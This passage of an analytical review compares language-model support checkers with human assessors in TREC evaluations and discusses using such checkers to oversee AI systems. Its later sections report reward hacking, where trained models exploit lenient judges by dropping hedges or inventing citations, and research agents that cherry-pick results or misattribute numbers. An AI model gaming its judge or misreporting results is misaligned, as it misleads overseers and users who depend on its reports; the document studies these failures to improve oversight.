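When the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72% and kappa to about 0.57. An unsure assessor can leave the suggested label in place, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those topics. Consistent with this, cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the assessor chose "none" were about as common as before (6.3% against 5.9%), but "partial" against "none" disagreements fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%. The assessors seem to have kept correcting gross errors but accepted more borderline labels. The two conditions also used different topics, so easier topics could explain part of the rise. Having assessors judge the same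 pairs both ways would separate the two effects.

GPT-4o and the human assessors both made clear mistakes. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes missed a detail at the end of a sentence and chose "full support". The assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One of them chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors also occasionally chose "full support" when the passage contained no evidence, perhaps because they already knew the fact.

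### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, about 15 per topic. To find out which had been right more often, they had one new person label the pairs from scratch.

| How the assessor had worked | New label matched the assessor | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Shown GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 11% |

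The new person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.29 and 0.27 in the two conditions) than with the assessors (−0.03 and 0.07). The paper takes this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors.

A sample made only of disagreements can show which side a third reader tends to take, but not how often either side is right overall, because it leaves out every pair on which they agreed, including those where both were wrong. It also lowers the kappas compared with ordinary data. The sample can still be used to estimate how much more often the third reader would agree with GPT-4o than with the assessor over all pairs. That gap is zero where GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label, and it was 20 points on the 44% of from-scratch pairs in dispute, so it is about 9 points overall.

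Even that gap may reflect the new person's leniency more than GPT-4o's accuracy. The new person chose "full support" for half of the 537 pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47%. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about 70% of the from-scratch disagreements, so a lenient reader would often side with it even if the stricter label was right. Several readers following a rule on how much they may infer would be a better test than a single reader.

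Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, label the disputed pairs with GPT-4o's prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs and 0.46 on the others, while its kappa with the assessors was negative on both. Llama repeated too many of GPT-4o's departures from the assessors for them to be random errors, so the two models share a way of judging. Both labeled about half of the pairs "partial". Their way of judging may sometimes be better than the assessors', but their agreement is not evidence of that, since the new person sided with GPT-4o only about half the time. Pavlíček and colleagues found similar overlap in the errors of models from two other companies.

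### TREC 2025 and RAGTIME

The following year's contest used longer questions and a newer judge but kept the same grading rules. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares NIST assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 17 topics. It compares the scores of whole submissions and gives no agreement rate for single verdicts.

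The published scores cover 55 submissions that both GPT-OSS and the human assessors judged. On weighted recall, the share of an answer's sentences that have support, their rankings have a Kendall's tau of about 0.84. But GPT-OSS gave every submission a higher score than the assessors did, by 2 to 31 percentage points and about 13 on average. The largest gap was for a submission that the assessors scored at 48% and the model at 79%, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the level of whole submissions, which is fair for the ranking but not for the scores.

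*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The evaluation needed 25,032 judgments of whether a document supported a sentence, but an error in assigning the work left 7,961 of them, nearly a third, without a human label. The organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill these in. On a balanced sample of 1,000 sentence-document pairs that people had judged, the model's precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. The organisers had found a similar level of agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves.

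The precision figure holds only for a balanced sample. If half the pairs were supported, the two figures imply that GPT-5 Mini passed about 18.5% of the unsupported pairs and flagged about 18.6% of the supported ones. If only 40% of pairs were supported and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 0.75.

Lawrie and colleagues measured how much the filled-in labels mattered by scoring the reports twice more, once as if every missing pair had support and once as if none did. The ranking with GPT-5 Mini's labels was close to the one that assumed support for none of the missing pairs (tau of 0.91) and very different from the one that assumed support for all of them (0.48). They conclude that the model was very strict. But its precision and recall on the balanced sample were nearly equal, so it passed about as many pairs there as the assessors did. The missing pairs may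 have had worse support than the others, or the model may have behaved differently on them. Labelling a few hundred of them by hand would show which explanation is right.

A separate program based on Llama 3 70B scored the same reports. Its ranking of submissions by sentence support had a tau of 0.66 with the ranking from the mostly human labels. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.44 for single topics. A version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between submissions with similar scores was lower, at 0.52, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement.

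The program also scored ten of the multilingual submissions above 0.9, while the same ten scored between 0.49 and 0.64 under the mostly human labels. Lawrie and colleagues write that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. That conclusion fits the program's scores much better than the human ones, even if GPT-5 Mini's labels lower the human scores somewhat.

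### Good rankings from wrong verdicts

GPT-4o's verdicts at TREC 2024 gave much the same ranking as the assessors' (tau above 0.79) despite the many disagreements. Equal error rates for every system would produce this result, because then

measured support = false acceptance rate + (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate) × true support

Suppose a checker accepts 25% of unsupported sentences and rejects 25% of supported ones, about the error rates GPT-4o had at TREC 2024 when only full support counts. A system whose citations support 60% of its sentences then scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 55%, and one with 40% scores 45%. The checker ranks the two systems correctly even though a quarter of its verdicts are wrong, but it shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 10.

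The smaller gap matters when systems are close. At TREC 2024, assessors made about 150 from-scratch judgments per submission. With samples of that size and independent errors, this checker would rank the 60% system above the 40% one about 96% of the time. If the systems were only 5 points apart, it would rank the better one higher about two times in three, compared with four in five for a perfect checker.

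A high tau therefore depends partly on how much the systems differ. In 2025 the assessors' scores ran from about 3% to 84%, and almost any judge would order the extremes correctly. Among the 25 submissions that the assessors ranked 16th to 40th, which scored between 34% and 49%, tau between the assessors and GPT-OSS is only about 0.52, meaning they order nearly a quarter of the pairs of submissions differently. A developer choosing between two versions of the same system is usually comparing scores this close.

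The error rates may also differ between systems, for example if one copies wording from its sources and another paraphrases. The formula then no longer preserves the order of the systems. This is one possible reason GPT-OSS moved a submission up 11 places.

### Whether to replace the assessors

Researchers at TREC disagree about whether this evidence justifies replacing human judges with language models. Supporters argue that people are expensive and make mistakes, and that the ranking of systems barely changes when a model does the judging. Critics include Charles Clarke, Laura Dietz, and Ian Soboroff of NIST. They have written mainly about judging whether a document is relevant to a query, but their objections also apply to judging whether evidence supports a claim.

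One objection is that automatic judging is circular. The systems under test often use the same language model as the judge, or a similar one, to write answers and choose citations, so the judge will accept errors it shares with them. Developers can then tune a system to the judge, which makes a high correlation with human judges on last year's submissions weak evidence of agreement on those tuned this year. This happened on a small scale with ALCE, where choosing answers by their automatic score raised that score almost twice as much as it raised the human score.

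Another objection is that the judge limits what an evaluation can recognise, so a system that interprets a source more accurately than the judge will lose points where they disagree. Human assessors who skim cause the same problem, as the Joe Jonas example shows, but people with different habits make different mistakes, and others can re-judge their work. The high agreement between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that adding a second model corrects fewer mistakes than adding a second person.

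The evidence supports using a model to separate good submissions from poor ones. People still need to judge a sample to choose among close competitors or to report what share of citations support their claims.

### Testing for replacement

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted person did. It requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when many crowd workers each label a few.

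Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Their test draws a random sample of items and takes three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one label per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this 300 times with new samples. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, replacing a person lowers alpha by less than a margin:

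margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

In the AIS study, annotators had an alpha of 0.76 on the support question for one set of conversations. The margin for that set would be 0.024, so alpha with the model in the panel would have to stay above about 0.736 in nearly every round.

In simulations with 200 items and a known right answer, the test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and under 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat too high because they chose the best prompts on the same data. A sample of about 100 items was often enough.

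None of the 20 datasets covers citations. The closest are ChaosNLI, on entailment, and SummEval, on the quality of summaries. On ChaosNLI, putting a model in the panel raised alpha or left it unchanged for 8 of 11 models. On SummEval, where people agreed much more (alpha of 0.60 against 0.28), this was true of only two models. Results varied so much between datasets that passing on one is weak evidence of passing on another.

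The replacement test swaps only one of three annotators for the model, so passing it doesn't justify removing all three. It measures whether the model preserves what the annotators have in common, including any mistakes they share. If most annotators skim long passages, a model that reads them properly could fail. The test also treats false acceptances and false rejections alike, which an overseer may not want to do. A model that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

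Neither test works for the TREC studies, because only one assessor labelled each pair. Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines could supply suitable data, since three workers judged each of 250 responses.

### Correcting a checker's estimate

The correction for a judge's known errors, described earlier for three grades of support, reduces to one formula when the verdict is yes or no. Suppose a checker has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and flags 17% of the claims in a large set of reports. Then

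share unsupported = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

= (0.17 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.10

Of 1,000 claims, 100 lack support, and the checker flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 supported claims, for a total of 170. The uncorrected estimate of unsupported claims is therefore 17%, although the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

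von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, publish figures that show the formula at work on a related task. GPT-4o mini judged whether a search had found everything needed to answer a question. With one search method, it said yes in 26% of cases. It was right about 77% of the successful searches and wrongly approved 17% of the failed ones, so the corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.17)/(0.77 − 0.17), or 15%, which is the true rate. This match is guaranteed, because the researchers measured the error rates on the same data. It doesn't show that the rates would hold on new data.

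The formula can also expose a misprint. For the task of judging whether answers were correct, the paper's table lists a true success rate of 0.21 for all three models that wrote answers. The formula gives 0.31 to 0.32, close to the 0.30 to 0.33 that the paper reports for the same models elsewhere. The table apparently repeats the success rate of the search by mistake.

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. In the example, if the false rejection rate is really 12%, the estimate falls from 10% to 7.4%. If the false acceptance rate is really 30%, the estimate rises only to 11.7%. When most claims have support, the false rejection rate matters more because it applies to many more claims. If this checker flagged only 8% of claims, the estimate would be negative, which would suggest that the error rates were measured on different material.

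Having only a few hundred human labels limits the precision of the estimate, however many claims the checker evaluates. Von Däniken and colleagues started with 200 human-labelled cases and added 5,000 labelled only by the judge. The interval around one estimate narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0, and the estimate's average error hardly changed. They attributed this to the judge's high rate of false approvals.

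If the 200 labelled claims are a random sample from the reports in question, the overseer may do better to count the unsupported claims directly than to use the formula. Counting gives 10% with a standard error of about 2 points, while estimating the two error rates from the same 200 claims and then applying the formula gives a standard error of about 3 points. The formula is more useful when the labelled claims come from elsewhere, or when the researchers picked equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, as in RAGTIME's sample of 1,000. In that case, counting would not measure the real share of unsupported claims, but the error rates could still apply.

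### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Seo and colleagues found a label error rate of 6.7%, and errors at that rate distort some measures far more than others.

Suppose a checker makes no mistakes on 1,000 claims, 900 of which are supported. If 6.7% of the labels in each group are wrong, the benchmark will label about 60 supported claims as unsupported and about 7 unsupported claims as supported. Its "unsupported" group will then contain about 93 claims that are unsupported and 60 that are supported. The checker accepts those 60, so its measured false acceptance rate is 60/153, or 39%. Its measured false rejection rate is under 1%. Its overall accuracy of 93% gives little indication that the false acceptance rate is so inflated.

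Assessors' errors at TREC may account for part of GPT-4o's false acceptance rate of about a quarter, since an assessor who overlooks a statement in a passage can label a supported citation unsupported. When most claims have support, a researcher who wants a reliable false acceptance rate should have someone re-read every claim that was labeled unsupported but passed by the checker. This group is small, but re-reading only these claims can lower the measured rate and never raise it, so a sample of the other verdicts should also be re-checked.

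The correction formula can't remove this kind of error. The perfect checker flags 10% of the claims, which is the true share of unsupported claims. Entering its measured error rates of 39% and 0.8% into the formula changes that figure to 15%, the share of claims marked unsupported in the faulty labels.

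## Using support checkers in the oversight of AI systems

Whether a support checker can replace a person depends on how its verdicts are used, because the use determines how much a wrong verdict matters. When a developer averages thousands of verdicts to compare two systems, many errors cancel out. This doesn't happen when a program deletes a sentence because of a single verdict.

### Comparing systems

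At TREC, language models ranked the submissions much as people did but gave them higher scores. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between rankings and scores for papers written by AI agents. The papers came from the public benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote one paper on each of fifteen open research problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged whether each paper matched the work the agent had done, and for the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the 135 papers again with the same instructions.

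Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by open models. But Opus passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and they disagreed on 8. The judges also ran in different software, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A checker can therefore replace people for ranking systems that perform very differently, but not for publishing a pass rate, which here doubled when the judge changed.

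### Filtering answers before release

The example checker from the previous section flagged 80 of 100 unsupported claims and 90 of 900 supported ones. Suppose these are all cited claims in one report, and a program deletes every flagged sentence. The unsupported share falls from 10% to 2.4% (20 of 830), but the program deletes more supported sentences (90) than unsupported ones (80).

Checkers tend to reject faithful paraphrase and claims that rely on background knowledge, so deleting the sentences they reject will push a report towards near-copies of its sources. Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. If a report says that a drug cut relapses, and the next sentence says that patients over 60 saw no benefit, deleting the second sentence implies that the drug helped older patients too.

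Sending flagged sentences back to the system for rewriting avoids this but gives errors more chances to pass. Suppose the checker passes 20% of bad citations, its errors are independent, and each rewrite changes the wording but not the unsupported content. After the first check and two rewrites, 49% of the bad citations (1 − 0.8³) will have passed. Filtering without human review makes sense only where a missing sentence does little harm, and the program should then allow at most one rewrite.

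### Choosing which citations a person reads

With the same report and checker, a person could read the sources for the 170 flagged citations and find 80 bad ones, leaving 20 bad ones among the 830 unread. Reading the sources for 170 randomly chosen citations would uncover about 17 bad ones.

Whether a person should read only the flagged citations depends on how much harm a missed error does. At these rates, reading the 170 flagged citations finds 80 errors, or one for every 2.1 sources read. Reading the other 830 as well would find 20 more, or one for every 41.5 sources. The person should therefore read only the flagged citations if missing an error is as bad as having to read ten more sources, but should read everything if it is as bad as having to read 100 more. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of bad citations.

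| Unsupported, of 1,000 | Person reads | Unsupported found | Unsupported passed | Reading only flagged citations is best if a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 2 | 13 to 447 readings |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 10 | 3.4 to 87 readings |
| 100 | 170 | 80 | 20 | 2.1 to 42 readings |
| 300 | 310 | 240 | 60 | 1.3 to 11.5 readings |
| 500 | 450 | 400 | 100 | 1.1 to 5.5 readings |

When few citations are bad, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and the scheme is worthwhile only if errors have serious consequences. When half are bad, the checker is little help, because the person still reads 450 sources and almost one in five of the unread citations is unsupported. Sending the whole report back would be better. The scheme works best when between a few percent and perhaps a fifth of citations are bad. In Onweller and colleagues' test, even the best research agent had 23% bad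 citations, though that figure is probably too high.

The table assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If they wrongly clear one in ten of the bad citations they read, 28 errors remain in the middle row instead of 20.

### Tracing numbers in papers written by AI agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested dividing the work between a simple program, a language model and people. They took numerical claims from papers in *Into the Unknown* and asked whether each number came from the experiment the claim described. This is the same question as in a support check, except that the evidence was the agent's own result files instead of a cited page.

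People labelled 211 such claims and found that 53 were not traceable to the right result. In 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its proposed method with the baseline's score, and another reported a line from a timing log as a measured result. Searching the files for the number would therefore miss these 47 errors.

The researchers' checker uses no language model and follows fixed rules:

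1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper.
3. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are the same claim with the last digits of the number slightly changed.
4. It certifies the claim if the best score passes a threshold and no decoy scores as high.

One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the claim.

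The researchers compared this checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the sentence and the three best-matching entries. The table covers the 129 claims not used to tune any method, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
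| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Checker and Opus both accept | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The checker and Opus have equal precision, but of the 53 untraceable claims among all 211, Opus accepted 19 (36%) and the checker accepted 7 (13%). In all 19 that Opus accepted, the number existed in the files but belonged to a different result.

The proposal is for the checker to certify what it can, for the language model to sort the rest, and for people to make the final decision on whatever the checker did not certify. The published counts show what each group would contain:

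| Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Accepts | 52 | 51 |
| Certifies | Rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Does not certify | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Does not certify | Rejects | 22 | 3 |

A person who read only the 27 claims that Opus rejected would find 24 of the 35 bad ones. A person who read all 77 claims that Opus and the checker did not both accept would find 34. The proposal as written also accepts the five claims that the checker certified and Opus rejected, all of which were wrong. Requiring both to accept a claim would be better, because it would exclude those five without losing any of the traceable claims that the checker certifies.

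People would have more to read in practice than in the study, because the researchers deliberately sampled many certified claims. In whole papers, the checker certified only about 23% of the result numbers. Two members of the research team provided the labels, and Opus could choose only among entries that the checker's search had found.

The checker would make a poor filter. In the held-out test papers, 19 of the 31 claims it did not certify were traceable, so deleting all 31 would have removed more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

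The checker may also be a poor way to compare agents. It certified 63% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those in papers by the seven agents that did not use OpenAI's models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker's recall on labelled claims was about the same for Sol (50%) as for the other agents (49%). But about 40% of the labelled claims were deliberately drawn from certified ones, which pulls the measured recall towards a similar level for every agent. If the checker certified 63% of Sol's numbers and about nine in ten certificates were right, its true recall on Sol's papers must be at least about 57%. Some of the gap may therefore come from how clearly each agent labels its result files.

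### Checkers as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A support checker could supply the score, which would reward good citations without paying people to read the sources.

GopherCite, a 2022 DeepMind system, backed its answers with quotations. According to Leung and colleagues, a separate model judged whether each quotation supported the claim, and its yes-or-no predictions served as the reward. The slightly earlier *WebGPT* relied on people's preferences between cited answers.

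Newer systems use the kinds of checkers described in earlier sections. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses an NLI model to reward citations that support the answer, alongside rewards for correct answers and for refusing questions the documents can't answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with instructions to count a statement as fully supported if the source supports most of its information. A model therefore gains little or nothing by removing one invented detail from an otherwise good sentence.

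#### How a lenient judge passes on its leniency

Suppose the 100 unsupported citations in the earlier example consist of 80 wrong facts and 20 dropped hedges, such as a missing "may". The checker misses 5% of the wrong facts and 80% of the dropped hedges, roughly the rate at which judges missed dropped hedges in Chen and colleagues' study. It therefore passes 4 wrong facts and 16 dropped hedges, or 20 of the 100 citations.

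Training against this checker penalises wrong facts almost every time but dropped hedges only occasionally. If another part of the reward favours confident answers, the model will learn to drop more hedges. Suppose it now produces 20 wrong facts and 80 dropped hedges. The checker passes 1 of the wrong facts and 64 of the dropped hedges, so its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 65% even though the checker has not changed.

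An overseer using the same checker would think the system had improved. The number of flags would fall from 170 to 125, and the correction formula, with the old error rates, would give an unsupported share of 3.6%, although the true share would still be 10%.

#### Evidence that this happens

The best evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. Each question had a checklist of criteria, and a judge decided which ones an answer met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% in both fields.

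At regular checkpoints, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The share of errors among the new credits could rise just because real improvements run out. Two other results are harder to explain that way. The scores given by the weak judge kept rising after those given by the three stronger models had levelled off. And on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

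The judges' errors resemble those of citation checkers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of errors), when it implied the required content without stating it (35%), and when it covered a related point or just the general topic (29%). The strong judge made far fewer errors, but in nearly the same proportions. These criteria mostly test whether an answer contains something, not whether a source supports it, so applying the result to citations is an inference. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

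A strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. In medicine, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A reward for citation support could similarly encourage a model to add unnecessary sentences that are easy to support.

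There is some evidence that training with a weak judge can still improve an agent. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with checklists that change during training. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 53.9 to 59.6 when GPT models wrote and applied the checklists, and to 58.3 when the much weaker Qwen3-8B did. But these averages cover the whole answer and don't show whether the agent also learned to exploit the judge's errors on citations.

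DR Tulu also had a separate reward for citations, but Shao and colleagues found that the agent performed about as well when they turned this reward off partway through training. Their changing checklists can include penalties for tricks that appear during training, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

Leung and colleagues suggest that training a model with a judge that is too strict could teach it to hedge too much or cite less, but they did not train one to test this.

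#### Rewards that count citations

A reward that counts citations without checking them is worse than a lenient checker. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in post-trained models but not in the three original base models.

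The study also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, without information about whether the cited works existed. This model scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. The study concludes that a reward for looking well sourced may have caused the invented citations, but that it has not proved this. The models may have been following the instruction to cite, and the study wrongly predicted where invented citations would be most common.

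#### Keeping a reward honest

Developers can check during training whether a model is exploiting its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, and tracks how often the training judge credits something the stronger one rejects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that puts a known bias into the judge to study how the bias leads to exploitation. The same design would work for citations. A researcher could make a checker ignore dropped hedges, train a model on it, and have people count the hedges in the model's reports.

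Until someone has done this, a support checker should be only one part of a reward, and overseers should not rely on the same checker to audit the finished system.

### What better accuracy would not fix

A second checker adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each pass 20 of 100 unsupported citations. About 4 will get past both if their errors are independent, but all 20 will if their errors are the same. Language models from different companies often share mistakes, as GPT-4o and Llama did at TREC. The errors of the number checker and Opus were closer to independent. On the 129 claims, they accepted 6 and 11 of the 35 untraceable numbers. By chance, about two would be accepted by both, and the actual count was one. These counts are small, but they suggest that a different kind of method makes a better second check than another company's language model.

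The system that wrote the report may also share errors with the checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing, but their own results on this are unclear. Opus recorded fewer failures than GPT-6 Astra for every group of agents, and the difference was largest for Anthropic's agents, at 8.6 percentage points. However, the variation between groups could be due to chance, and the relative difference was larger for OpenAI's agents.

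Sharing a text pipeline creates the same risk. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) reports a fault in the system it describes that removed the passage containing the answer in 118 of 221 selected cases before the model received the text. If such a fault removed a correction from a source, both the writer and the checker would accept the outdated statement.

Support checkers can miss one-sided evidence. Suppose five trials tested a drug, and only one found that it cut relapses by a third. A report that claims this effect and cites only that trial would pass even a perfect support check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study of AI research agents. The agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Every reported number could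 still have been traceable. Finding such errors requires searching for evidence against the claim. A support checker doesn't do this because it starts from the sources cited in the report.

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false if the source is unreliable. A number traced to the right experiment is only as reliable as that experiment. Ozturk and Aydiner make the same point about audit records, which can be complete, signed and independently verifiable while describing a wrong answer.

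Seeing a checker's verdict can sway human reviewers. At TREC, people agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts more often when they saw them first. Ozturk and Aydiner also cite research showing that people rely too much on plausible machine output and sometimes reject sound help. Sending reviewers only flagged citations can lead to both mistakes, because they know the machine's verdict on each one and may start to dismiss flags when more than half are false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly cleared a quarter of the 80 bad citations that the checker flagged, 40 would remain instead of 20. Mixing in citations that the checker passed, without showing the verdicts, would reduce the verdicts' influence on reviewers.

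**Manipulated sources.** The author of a web page can also write text meant to influence an automated judge.

### Whether people still need to read

One argument for replacing human readers with automatic checkers is that most AI-written reports would otherwise go unchecked, since nobody will read 1,000 sources. People also make mistakes. At TREC, a new reader looking at disputed verdicts sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. When one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets matched on only 75%. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times and gave identical verdicts on 90% of criteria. Machines are cheaper and more consistent, and they are accurate enough for some narrow tasks. When the number checker and Opus both accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52.

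A consistent judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Two people following the same written rules agreed almost perfectly on whether numbers were traceable (a kappa of 0.96 on 48 claims), while Opus's agreement with the human labels was much lower (0.64). Opus also accepted more than a third of the untraceable numbers, the errors an overseer most needs to catch. The figures that make it look safe to replace human checkers come from human labels. They can stop being true when the subject changes or when developers train the system against the checker, and nobody would know without new human labels. Responsibility is a separate reason to keep people involved. Ozturk and Aydiner argue that making evidence easier to inspect does not transfer accountability from the people who make a decision to the system.

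The case for keeping human reviewers is stronger when a decision rests on a single claim, but they don't need to read everything. In the example with 1,000 citations, an overseer could read the 170 flagged citations and a random 100 of the 830 that passed. If the checker still performs as measured, that sample should contain two or three bad citations, and the chance of finding six or more is only about 3%. If training has raised the false acceptance rate to 65%, the sample should contain about seven, and the chance of finding six or more is about 75%. Repeating the sampling with each new batch of reports would make such a change very unlikely to go unnoticed for long.
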